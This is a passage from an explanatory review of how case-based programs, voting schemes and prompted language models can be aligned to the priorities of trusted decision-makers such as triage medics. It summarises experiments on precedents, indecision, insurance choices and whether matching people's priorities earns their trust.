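3. The program adopted the most common decision among the chosen precedents, using the closest case to break ties.

Chen and Zhang also ran both methods with GPT-4 Turbo in place of the participants. They counted a moderation decision as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done. They counted a toxicity rating as correct if it matched the average rating from people in the same group, rounded to a whole number. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with cases than with rules.

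| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large and all in the same direction, but the samples were very small. Each participant judged only ten items. The human results for r/Coronavirus come from one batch of ten comments, and those for r/Games come from two batches. The r/Coronavirus gain for people was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). A cautious correction for the ten comparisons would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by ten, leaving only one significant result.

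The comparison also favoured cases, because the past decisions came from the same moderators or the same group of raters whose judgements counted as correct. The toxicity guidelines were identical for both Prolific groups, so they could not reflect any difference between them. The experiment shows that a group's past decisions contain information that its written rules leave out, though better-written rules might recover some of it.

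After marking the precedents, participants also gave their own decision, which could differ from the one the precedents implied. In the four groups where binding precedents had produced significant gains, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on rules. The benefit may therefore depend on having to follow relevant precedents, not just see them. But Chen and Zhang compared binding and free decisions with the rules rather than with each other, and a real benefit from free decisions could easily go undetected in such small samples. In r/AmItheAsshole, by contrast, free decisions beat the rules by 20 points, while binding ones brought no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's more permissive moderation made a difference.

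"Binding" is also weaker here than in Horty's model. Participants said whether a past case applied but not why, and the program then counted votes. The method is close to nearest-neighbour selection, with a person or language model removing poor matches. Retrieving more cases, from one up to 15, had no consistent effect on accuracy, although results were less predictable with very few.

These tasks had recorded answers to match and carried little immediate danger. A fairer test for triage would compare the two methods on decisions by the same medics, using guidelines they had helped write. It would also need to examine cases where the precedents took priority over a medic's own judgement.

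### Predicting how a model will extend its cases

A collection of cases is useful only if its users can roughly predict how a program will apply it to a new situation. Nicholas Caputo argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2024) that nobody can fully predict this for a language model that reasons from cases. His essay is about the approach behind Case Repositories, and he has since begun working with that team.

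The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gives the example of a father who takes off his hat before entering a church and tells his son to do likewise. The boy may not know which parts of the example to copy, such as whether the rule applies to all hats or to all solemn buildings. A language model faces the same difficulty. It might learn from cases about children using the internet that age matters, but not whether age should matter in the same way for medical advice.

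In Case Repositories, experts identify the features that matter before a language model writes variations on the original cases. Caputo thinks this helps too little because it doesn't determine how the model will combine those features later. Caputo also objects that it excludes the views of anyone who wasn't among the experts. Adding enough examples to cover almost every situation would be impractical.

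His remedy is to have the public discuss principles and cases together. People would first propose principles, such as fairness. A language model would write cases that test what each principle means, and people would decide those cases and record their reasons. Some cases would involve several principles, and people who had chosen different principles would judge these cases. Where they agreed on the result despite their different principles, the system would store an incompletely theorized agreement, which would serve as a fixed point for later decisions.

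People would also discuss how the model should extend the cases. Caputo compares this to Congress's power to overturn a court's decision by law when it thinks the judges have extended earlier rulings badly. The public could similarly tell a model that it had drawn the wrong lesson from a precedent.

The proposal would add the decision-maker's own reasons, which neither the Delegate's cases nor Chen and Zhang's precedents include. If a medic records that she treated A because of the bleeding, a program has less basis for treating A's age as the explanation. Triage would still need experts at the start, because few members of the public know which signs predict internal bleeding, even though they can judge whether a casualty's age should affect his claim to treatment.

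Recorded reasons also need interpretation. A medic might write that she chose a casualty because he was "in more danger". She could mean that he would die sooner or that he was more likely to die, and the two may not be true of the same casualty. A follow-up case could show which she meant, but its answer would also need interpretation. Caputo accepts that only experiments can show whether his proposals would improve alignment. One test would be to ask people to predict a model's decisions in unfamiliar cases, first from its precedents alone and then with the recorded reasons as well.

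## What the system does when trusted people disagree

Suppose a hospital trusts ten medics to guide the Trustworthy Algorithmic Delegate. Five score 0.1 on quality of life and five score 0.9. The program can store decisions from all ten, but it needs a target before it can act. In the earlier example, it estimated that treating casualty A expressed a value of 0.78 and treating casualty B a value of 0.28. The table shows what five designs would do if that choice came up 100 times.

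| Design | Result over 100 identical choices | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use the average, 0.5 | B every time | No medic has a priority of 0.5 |
| Follow one named medic | A every time or B every time | The outcome depends on who is in charge |
| Match the group's distribution | A about 50 times and B about 50 times | Identical casualties get different treatment |
| Take a vote | A tie, which an eleventh medic would break the same way every time | A majority of one decides everything |
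| Hand the choice to a person | Whatever that person decides | Casualties wait for the answer |

Averaging the medics' views here gives the same five of the ten medics their way every time. The program chooses B only because B's estimate of 0.28 is slightly closer to the target of 0.5 than A's 0.78. If one different neighbour lowered B's estimate to 0.2, the program would treat A every time instead. An average can also favour an option that nobody wants. Suppose the program could divide the last supplies between the two men, and it estimated that option at 0.5. That would match the target exactly, even if all ten medics expected both men to die.

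Following one person avoids this problem because someone actually holds the priorities the system is trying to match. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested three language models on pairs of patients and used his own decisions as the standard because clinicians disagree about triage. When he changed the standard to put patients with eye pain first, the ranking of the models shifted considerably. Likewise, if a hospital used its chief surgeon's decisions as the standard, replacing the surgeon might change which program fits best.

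A program could match the group's distribution by picking one of the ten profiles at random for each decision. An untreated soldier's family might then learn that another man with the same injuries had received care that morning, and that the only reason for the difference was a random draw. A good match over many decisions can also hide bad individual choices. A program that treated A every morning and B every afternoon could reproduce the group's curve exactly, and a score that compares only the curves would miss the problem.

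A design that hands cases back needs a rule for when to do it. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) studies such rules for kidneys from deceased donors, based on uncertainty in predicting whether transplant centres will accept a kidney within the first 100 places on the offer list. For disagreement about values, a program could run the same choice with targets of 0.1 and 0.9 and refer it to a person only if the answers differed. Here they differ, since 0.1 favours B and 0.9 favours A. If both targets gave the same answer, the program could act without waiting for the medics to agree.

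The original plan for In the Moment was to match a group's variability first and one person second, using two of the five designs in turn. Hall reports that Viktoria Greanya of Parallax explained the second phase by saying that everybody decides differently, so the program should match whoever is delegating to it. This makes it clear which medic to follow. The first phase is harder to apply to a single casualty, because variability is a property of many decisions. The plan did not include voting, and DARPA's aim of keeping humans "off the loop" left little room for handing cases back to them.

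### Letting models of people vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a voting system on a very large scale. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The system has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. About 1.3 million visitors made 18 million comparisons, or roughly 14 each.
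2. A program learns a separate model of each person's preferences.
3. The program averages the models into one, because a car has no time to poll a million models in an emergency.
4. In a new dilemma, the car takes the option that scores highest on the averaged model.

Each model is a list of weights, β, with one weight for each feature of an outcome, such as how many girls or dogs it involves. The probability that a person prefers outcome x to outcome z is:

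P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

The expression in brackets is the difference between the two outcomes on each feature. Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives a total, which the function Φ turns into a probability. If the total is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either outcome.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for preferences of this form, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. The option that scores highest in the averaged model wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

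They also compared the averaged model with a *Borda count* among the individual models, in which each voter ranks the options and an option earns one point for every option ranked below it. The two methods chose the same winner in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with a vote among the models, but the models themselves may be inaccurate. In simulations where the researchers knew the true preferences, models trained on 30 comparisons per person led to the right winner 84% of the time. Real visitors made only about half as many comparisons. The researchers expect much of this error to cancel out across so many people. They also accept that the features are open to dispute, since they include gender and profession but leave out the probability of harm, which a triage medic would need to consider.

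Averaging people's weights can give a minority less influence than its share of the population. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a population of two groups, each with its own shared set of weights, and counts how often the minority wins the cases on which the groups disagree. A 40% minority wins about 37% of those cases if the two sets of weights are at right angles, but only about 26% if the angle widens to 150 degrees, so the minority loses more influence the more it disagrees with the majority. If the two groups are equal in size and their weights are exact opposites, as in an extreme version of the ten medics' split, the weights cancel and averaging produces no preference.

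People also have a reason to exaggerate if they know that a program will average their answers. Suppose six medics have a priority of 0.7 and four have a priority of 0.1, so the honest average is 0.46. If the six answer as though their priority were 1.0, the average rises to 0.64, much closer to the 0.7 they want. In Feffer and colleagues' model, the majority can always find answers that make the result match its true preferences exactly. Whenever neither group could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every disputed case.

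The system could instead take the median of each weight, so that no single person gains by exaggerating. But the majority would then win every disputed case, even when everyone is honest. If the system follows a randomly chosen person, each group gets a share of the decisions in proportion to its size, and no one has a reason to lie. Economists have long considered this method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance.

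### Keeping the voters separate

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues kept each person's model separate and had the models vote on every decision. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. Staff had been allocating the food by hand, often based on convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

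Over a year, staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations built models of how they thought the charity should choose. Of the 23 people who began, 15 completed every individual session. Each then compared a model learned from their choices with scoring rules they had written themselves. Ten preferred the learned model. One of the other five kept his own rules, even though they predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

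The participants wanted unequal votes, and on average gave the charity's staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since only three staff members took part, each had about 15% of the vote. For each donation, the program lists the 12 organisations with the highest Borda scores and shows how each group ranked them, and a staff member makes the final choice. In a test on past donations, the program distributed food more equitably than the staff had, with no loss of efficiency.

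A Borda count does not always favour the majority's first choice. Suppose there are three casualties, and six medics rank them A, C, B while four rank them C, B, A. A gets 12 points, B gets 4 and C gets 14, so the program treats C, whom nobody ranked last. With only two casualties, however, a Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, so the same six medics could win every time.

Both voting systems learn from people's choices, as the Delegate does, but they reduce those choices to general weights. The weights are easy to compare between people, but they lose exceptions. For example, a medic might favour the worst-off casualty unless evacuation is hours away. A model that only adds up separate features can't represent that pattern, but a case base can if it contains both kinds of decision.

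Voting also gives each person a fixed share of influence, while a case-based program usually counts decisions. If a hospital counted precedents as Chen and Zhang did, a medic who had supplied 50 cases could easily outweigh one who had supplied ten. Designers who want every medic to have an equal say would need to correct for this.

### When people would rather not choose

The designs so far assume that every medic prefers one option. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to pick a patient in each of 15 questions. Another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%.

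The more popular patients received 83% of the votes in the group that had to choose, and neither splitting nor discarding the second group's coin flips reproduces that share. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient gives the more popular patients 77%, while discarding the coin flips gives them 89%. Both differences from 83% were statistically significant. If the two groups were otherwise alike, having to choose would have turned roughly 70% of the coin flips into votes for the more popular patient.

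Forcing people to choose can make a slight preference look like a firm priority. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, while most of those who were also allowed to flip a coin did so. Researchers using a triage probe with only two answers could likewise record a strong preference where a medic saw almost no difference between the options.

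People may also be undecided for different reasons. The options may seem too similar, both may be very good or very bad, or each may be better in some respects. McElfresh and colleagues turned these reasons into mathematical models and fitted them to individual participants' answers in a larger study. No single model fit clearly better than the rest, so designers can't assume that people always choose "flip a coin" for the same reason.

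Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put similar questions to nine language models released in 2024 and 2025. When forced to choose, people picked the less popular patient 17% of the time, compared with 6% or less for the models in that comparison. When a coin flip was available, people used it across most scenarios and the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with other options, such as "I need more information", made little difference overall. The models usually agreed with people on clear cases, so their decisiveness matters most on contested ones, where they often favoured a different patient from the human majority. Newer models may behave differently.

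The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Accuracy improved by up to about 20 percentage points, and models that had never expressed indecision began to do so. But more than 60% of their undecided answers were on questions where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. One likely reason is that the prompts described the two patients but not the person answering, so each model had to predict the answers of 132 people at once. People's inconsistency over time would also make the task harder.

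A system that hands cases back to people could have the right overall rate of indecision and still interrupt a medic over an easy choice, then decide a contested one by itself. A case-based system could store "would not choose" as a separate decision and refer a new case to a person when several of its nearest neighbours have that label. It should not record the answer as 0.5, because that would imply a moderate priority, which a medic who can't decide may not have.

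### Options that are on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some indecision comes from the options themselves. Most AI systems assume that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. Chang thinks two options can also be *on a par*, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, which describes her research project. This means that each is better in some respects, but neither is better overall and they are not equal. Two job candidates with different strengths might be on a par, and so might two very different careers.

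A common argument for this view relies on a small improvement. Suppose a medic can't say that either of two casualties, A and B, has the stronger claim. If their claims were exactly equal, a slight improvement in A's chance of recovery should make A's claim stronger. If she still can't choose, the claims were probably not equal. McElfresh and colleagues use the word "parity" more loosely, for a difference too small to support a preference. Chang's idea is closer to their model of conflict between good and bad features. That model was not the best fit for any of the 106 participants who sometimes flipped a coin. However, it is a crude test of her view, because it treats people as undecided unless one patient is better on every feature.

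One objection is that the medic may be mistaking ignorance for parity. One casualty may have the stronger claim, and she may not know which. The small-improvement argument can't rule this out. If she is very unsure how the two claims compare, a slightly better prognosis for A won't remove her uncertainty, so she would hesitate in the same way.

Chang answered this in a 2002 article, *The Possibility of Parity*, with cases where ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Someone tasting a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may find that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee. They can hardly be mistaken about this, because it concerns only their own taste. The reply makes it plausible that some hard choices do not come from ignorance, but it is less convincing for triage, where medics are ignorant of a great deal and have no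 special authority over whose claim is stronger.

Her proposal for machines does not depend entirely on this argument. The system would follow its criteria in ordinary cases and flag hard choices for people. In recruitment, the hiring committee would clarify which values matter most in that situation and commit to them. Its answer would decide the case and change how the algorithm handles later ones. Oxford described the project as a one-year effort using simplified models. A related early-stage project involving senior US and UK military leaders aimed to build personalised algorithms that help commanders recognise hard choices in war games and operations.

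The Delegate estimates a priority that a medic is supposed to have already, while Chang's proposed system would ask her to form one. If the casualties' claims are on a par, the five medics at 0.1 and the five at 0.9 may have made different commitments without either side being wrong. Averaging those commitments would then make no sense.

The difference between ignorance and parity still affects what a program should do after flagging a case. If the medic lacks information, the program should help her get it, perhaps by suggesting that she check a casualty's pulse again, but another measurement would waste time if the claims are on a par. Researchers could test for the difference by giving medics complete information in an exercise and seeing whether they still hesitate. A hospital could also use such exercises to find hard choices and commit to answers in advance, so that the program interrupts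 medics less often during an emergency.

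## How case-based systems compare with language models

Every design so far needs records of what trusted people decided, which take a lot of expert time to collect. A language model can attempt a triage choice without them because its training text contains a lot about medicine and what people value. Kitware's team in the In the Moment programme used language models, at first with written instructions alone and later with stored examples as well. In a direct test on insurance choices, prompted language models and the Delegate's method scored almost the same overall, but the language models did worse when the target was moderate.

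### Describing the target in words

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* tested the simplest version in 2024, on small models that are now well out of date. The prompt defines an attribute, describes how someone high or low on it behaves, and presents the scenario. For high moral desert, the instruction is to favour patients such as those hurt while helping others. The prompt contains no example decisions.

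A language model's answers can vary between runs, so the researchers collected ten for each scenario. Five came from a prompt describing the target and five from a prompt describing its opposite. Each answer to the first prompt added one vote to the selected option, and each answer to the second subtracted one from the selected option.

Suppose the target is high moral desert, A was hurt rescuing someone, and B's injuries look worse. The model tends to choose B whatever the prompt. It chooses A twice and B three times with the high prompt, and B all five times with the low prompt. Subtracting the low-prompt votes from the high-prompt votes gives A 2 − 0 = 2 and B 3 − 5 = −2, so the program treats A, although B won a simple majority of the first five answers. The subtraction cancels much of the model's default preference and leaves the effect of the prompt.

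The table shows how often the best of the four models, Llama 2 13B, chose the answer that fitted the target.

| Method | High targets | Low targets |
|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| One answer, target in the prompt | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Five answers for the target | 79.5% | 75.8% |
| One answer for the target, one for its opposite | 66.3% | 80.9% |
| Five answers for the target, five for its opposite | 83.0% | 86.4% |

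Repeating the question helped only when the researchers also subtracted votes. A single pair of answers did badly on high targets, perhaps because the votes cancel out whenever both prompts produce the same choice. The standard errors are about 4 to 7 percentage points, so the full method's gain on high targets could be due to chance, but its gain on low targets is more convincing. The method also failed with one model, Falcon 7B, which scored 46.5% and 48.9%.

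Some of the prompts show how hard it is to put a priority into words. The low-fairness prompt contains an instruction to favour people injured while being virtuous or innocent, which is close to the definition of high moral desert. The prompt for low risk aversion contradicts itself because it calls for a "superior expected outcome, even if the total expected value is lower". A model could follow these instructions perfectly and still fail to act on the intended priority.

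In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) ran the same triage scenarios on newer models. They put the target in the prompt but did not use vote subtraction. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a man who tried to stop him, and the thief is more seriously hurt. The model treated the thief first when it had no target, but when the target was high moral desert, it treated the other man and cited his "moral merit".

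Average accuracy ranged from 65.7% to 75.3%. Size made little difference. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 74.1%, and one with 7 billion scored 75.0%. Kaleido, a model trained to judge whether an action supports or opposes a given value, scored highest at 82.6%, but only 50% on fairness. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that these scores have no established connection to clinical results.

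### The pull of a model's own preferences

A program that ignores the target will average about 50% in these tests, because each of its answers fits either the high target or the low one. The scores for the two targets therefore have to be read separately. *DecisionFlow* reports both for 200 triage questions, a set its researchers revised and expanded from the original 62 after finding frequent errors. With no target, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the high answer 85.5% of the time and the low answer 14.5%. When the prompt stated the target, the scores were 88% and 22%. The model still chose the high answer in most cases where the prompt called for the low one.

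The DecisionFlow method makes the model work in stages:

1. It lists the facts relevant to each action, such as how badly each patient is hurt.
2. It weights those facts according to the target and drops the ones with little weight.
3. It builds a formula that scores each action.
4. It chooses the action with the highest score and writes an explanation.

This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 90.5% on high targets and 68% on low ones. The strongest alternative in the test, which used a simple majority of three answers, scored 89% and 49.5%. The test did not include vote subtraction, the step that had helped most with low targets in the earlier experiment, so it can't show whether the extra stages were necessary.

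Each stage can also introduce an error. In one scenario, patient A was ready for surgery and patient B had just arrived. The target was high continuing care, but the model's list of facts left out who was already receiving treatment, so the target could not affect the decision. In another, the model calculated scores of 1.26 and 1.17 for two strategies and then chose the lower-scoring one. Ordinary code would not make that mistake, which is a good reason to use it for the final comparison instead of the language model.

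### The health-insurance comparison

Mainali and colleagues compared the two approaches on choices among four insurance plans. They measured one attribute, risk tolerance, for the three invented buyers described earlier: Alex (0.0), Brie (0.5) and Chad (1.0). The case-based program learned from 5,000 training probes. GPT-4 and GPT-5 received no training examples and used the vote-subtraction method, with a separate prompt for each buyer. All three programs then answered the same 1,000 test probes once for each buyer, making 3,000 decisions per program.

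| Program | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Case-based | 0.892 |
| GPT-5 with prompts | 0.895 |
| GPT-4 with prompts | 0.892 |

GPT-5's lead is about nine decisions out of 3,000, which is too small to rank the programs. The language models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad, the two extreme buyers, but clearly weaker for Brie. The case-based program also did worst for Brie, but its accuracy fell less. Mainali and colleagues show the separate scores only in a chart, but if GPT-5 scored 99% for both Alex and Chad, its average of 89.5% would put its score for Brie at about 70%. Since the case-based program did better for Brie but no better overall, it must have done worse for Alex and Chad.

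Mainali and colleagues suggest that language itself may be the problem, because it is difficult to describe a moderate attitude to risk without using words for the two extremes. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that this is a hard limit. In a test of extraversion, models became steadily more extraverted as the requested intensity rose, including when they were steered by a prompt with examples. But a steady rise shows only that a "moderate" request produces a result somewhere between the extremes, not that the result is close to a target of 0.5.

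Vote subtraction may also have hurt Brie's results. She has no single opposite, so the program subtracted two votes generated with the prompt for one of the other buyers and three generated with the prompt for the other. Suppose one plan is right for both Brie and Alex, and it gets three of Brie's five votes while a second plan gets two. If the prompt for Alex also produces three votes for the first plan, subtracting them leaves that plan with zero, and the second plan can win. Mainali and colleagues did not vary this part of the method, so its effect on Brie's results is unknown.

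The labels came from the neural network described earlier, which matters most for interpreting the result. That network's training data included nobody rated as moderate, so the "correct" answers for Brie apparently depend on how the network filled in the middle of the scale. The case-based program learned from 5,000 examples of the network's scoring, while the language models were given none. The program's advantage for Brie could therefore mean that it handles moderate people better, or only that it learned to reproduce the network's scoring.

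The inputs differed too. The case-based program received structured numbers, while the language models received written descriptions. The test therefore compares two complete set-ups and can't isolate the effect of the reasoning method. Mainali and colleagues also ran the experiment only once. Repeated runs with new samples of probes would show how much the gap for Brie varies.

Systems with equal accuracy can also make their choices for different reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) measured how closely language models reproduced an organisation's decision policy as well as how often they reached its conclusions. In one field, models with similar accuracy followed the policy to very different degrees. In the insurance test, a program could likewise pick the right plan for Chad because it had the lowest premium, without weighing the risk of a large bill. This would matter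 only when the cheapest plan was also the safest.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the comparison using the much stronger models released since GPT-5. Better reasoning alone might not change the result much, since GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-5. A more useful repeat would replace the invented buyers with real people, including some whose measured priorities are moderate.

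### Giving the language model cases to read

Adams and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Steerable Pluralism*. For each new question, their program:

1. retrieves five labelled examples whose wording is most similar, while making sure that together they cover every possible score for the attribute;
2. shows a language model the attribute's definition and the five examples, and asks it to score all the available options from 0 to 100, with a sentence of reasoning before each score;
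3. repeats this for every attribute in the target;
4. uses ordinary code to choose the option whose scores are closest to the target.

In one example, the question is whether to end a relationship amicably or burn all bridges. On the care attribute, the amicable answer scores 83 and the other scores 0, so the amicable answer is selected when the target is 80 but not when it is 20. This last step is the same as the Delegate's, but a language model produces the scores, whereas the Delegate averages similar cases.

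The researchers tested the hybrid on two sets of questions with chatbot replies. One set had 336 test questions and concerned the six moral foundations. The other, HelpSteer2, had 500 test questions, with replies rated on qualities such as correctness and length. The table compares the hybrid's average accuracy on a sample of targets with that of a prompt that describes the target and lets the model choose. Random choices would be about 50% accurate.

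| Questions and model | Prompt alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations, Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral foundations, Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The hybrid did best in every comparison. It was about equally accurate whether all attributes were set high or all were set low, while prompting was noticeably worse on the low setting. But on moral questions, even the larger model was only about nine points better than chance, which is far too inaccurate to trust with a contested choice.

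Removing the retrieved examples lowered the hybrid's accuracy surprisingly little, by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points depending on the model and the questions. On the moral questions, 0.4 points is roughly one question out of 336. The uncertainty in such differences is larger than Adams and colleagues assume. They treat the differences as reliable because they averaged over thousands of targets, but all those targets used the same few hundred questions.

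When they also gave examples to a model that chose an answer directly, its accuracy fell slightly in three of four tests and rose slightly in the fourth. Most of the hybrid's advantage therefore seems to come from scoring the options first and leaving the choice to a formula. The examples help the model use the scale consistently, but they influence the choice less than a precedent would.

Examples may matter more in triage. A model's general training text covers kindness at length, but a model can't learn from it that choosing a soldier over an enemy should score 100 for ingroup bias in one team's data. When Adams and colleagues applied the hybrid to four attributes from In the Moment, adding examples reduced the error in its scores, and more accurate scores led to closer matches with the target. The hybrid's average alignment score was 31% higher than the baseline's, but the baseline had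 no information about the target, so this result doesn't show that the hybrid is better than a good prompt or the Delegate.

The hybrid is also slow. With the 3-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, it took 131 seconds for a moral question with six attributes, compared with about 8 seconds for a prompt alone. Faster hardware would help. The program can also store its scores, so trying a second target on the same question takes almost no extra time, but a medic with a new casualty would still have to wait for the first set of scores.

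*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) uses a language model to identify relevant past cases from their text, then applies a formal method related to Gould and colleagues' to work out what follows from them. This could save experts from coding every reason in every case by hand, which is one of the main drawbacks of the systems described earlier.

### Which method suits which task

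The case-based method is most attractive when a hospital already has many well-labelled decisions and must explain each new one. Prompting is better for starting quickly in a field without such a collection, provided the target is simple and someone checks the results. The hybrid is a reasonable choice when there are a few hundred examples and the target must be a number.

**Data.** Prompting a language model requires only a definition of each attribute, but a team still needs labelled decisions to test the prompt. The hybrid drew its examples from collections of 296 and 500 questions. The insurance system had 5,000 training probes, far more than a few triage experts could answer. Mainali and colleagues did not report how its accuracy changed with fewer probes, which is what a hospital would most need to know.

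The case-based program and the hybrid allow finer control than prompting because they accept any number as a target, while a prompt has to describe the target in words. Mainali and colleagues note that their system could use steps of 0.1, though they tested only three values. Prompting also works poorly with several attributes at once. On HelpSteer2, its accuracy fell to chance when the target included all five attributes.

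A system that responds to a target may still be a poor match for the people the target is meant to represent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a check that compares the system with independent evidence about those people, before and after steering:

improvement = D(default, people) − D(steered, people)

Here D is the distance between two patterns of choices. Suppose medics with a certain profile treat casualty A in 60% of similar cases. A model does so 40% of the time by default and 95% of the time when prompted with that profile. If D is the difference in percentage points, the improvement is 20 − 35 = −15. The prompt moved the model in the right direction but left it further from the medics than before. None of the experiments in this section made this comparison with the choices of real medics, so the results mainly show that the systems respond to targets.

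**New situations.** A language model can take account of details that the stored cases have no field for, such as a casualty's request that the medic treat his friend first. Prompting is also easier to move between fields. Mainali and colleagues adapted it from triage to insurance by writing new prompts, while the case-based program needed a new set of cases. But in an unfamiliar situation, a language model may rely on the preferences it acquired in training, which GPT-4o's results show can be strong. The insurance test and the hybrid's chatbot tests used questions from the same collections as their examples, so they provide little evidence about truly unfamiliar cases.

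**Consistency.** With a fixed case base and fixed settings, the case-based program can give the same answer every time if its simulations start from the same random numbers. Developers can also make a language model repeat its answers by turning off random sampling, as Ravichandran and colleagues did. But the answers may still change if the wording of a prompt changes slightly or the supplier replaces the model. A hospital that used prompts would need to test them again after every update.

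**Traceability.** A reviewer can trace the case-based program's choice to particular cases, but a prompted model offers only a written explanation, which may have little to do with how it reached its answer. The language-model system in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* displayed one explanation, chosen at random from the runs that supported the winning option. That explanation left out the votes subtracted for runs given the opposite prompt.

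One of those explanations concerns an ambulance crew that has already loaded an armed robber when they learn that the clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. The target was high continuing care, and the model's answer was to keep the robber in the ambulance. The explanation also included the claim that it would be wrong to judge a patient's worth by his actions. This is a position on moral desert, which was not part of the target, and a reader could easily mistake it for one of the user's priorities.

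The hybrid is easier to check because its scores are visible before the formula is applied. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) presents separate scoring as a way for people to review and challenge a recommendation. A medic could object that an option deserves 40 for quality of life, not 80, and see whether the recommendation changes. She still couldn't see how the model got from the five examples to 80, though an engineer could remove one example and run it again. McConomy (2026) describes a stricter method in which a language model marks each relevant condition as present, partly present or absent and quotes the evidence from the stored case. A reviewer can then check each judgement against the quotation.

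## Whether matching a person's priorities earns their trust

The In the Moment programme's hypothesis is that people delegate more readily to a system that shares their priorities. It failed its first structured test, in which medical staff did not reliably trust a closely matched system more than a poorly matched one. Later studies found a modest link, but the strongest results come from language models, not from case-based systems like the Trustworthy Algorithmic Delegate.

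### Calculating the alignment score

Cohn and colleagues compare a person's pattern of decisions with a system's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Call the person's pattern P, the system's pattern Q and the average of the two M. Then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The result is in bits and runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a medic treats the first casualty in 80% of similar choices and the second in 20%, while a system splits its choices evenly. P is (0.8, 0.2), Q is (0.5, 0.5) and M is (0.65, 0.35). The medic's sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.35), or about 0.078. The system's sum is about 0.068. The divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.073 bits. The team compares smooth curves, so it replaces each sum with an integral.

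The divergence rises as the match gets worse, so Cohn and colleagues have to reverse it to get an alignment score, but they don't specify how. Two simple ways are to subtract the divergence or its square root from 1, and these give quite different scores.

| Medic's choices | System's choices | Divergence | 1 − divergence | 1 − square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
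| 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% | 0.073 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 80% / 20% | 20% / 80% | 0.278 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With plain subtraction, a system that reverses the medic's preferences still scores 0.72. So a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the system makes her choice 70% of the time, and scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same conversion. The choice of conversion matters less when testing whether closer matches earn more trust, because both conversions rank the systems in the same order.

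### The first trust experiments

In their studies, Cohn and colleagues measured participants' profiles and then asked them to review decisions by several unnamed decision-makers. Participants rated how trustworthy each decision-maker was and said how willing they would be to delegate similar decisions to it. The researchers didn't tell them whether a person or a program had made the decisions, and showed them no alignment scores or explanations.

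The first test had 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. The systems aimed at 14 to 16 targets, and participants saw scenarios both as text and in virtual reality. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either value of life or quality of life. The team attributed this result to the unclear scenarios and shortage of probes mentioned earlier, and to training the systems on too narrow a range of situations.

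The study was also small. Later experiments suggest a correlation between alignment and trust of about 0.22, which a study of 32 people giving one rating each would detect less than a quarter of the time. These participants each gave several ratings, which helps, but the result is still poor evidence that alignment has no effect.

In the next study, the team used the clearer six-probe scenarios and new statistical method described earlier, and also showed participants the options that each decision-maker had rejected. For value of life, alignment now predicted both trust and willingness to delegate, but the results for quality of life were still weak or inconsistent.

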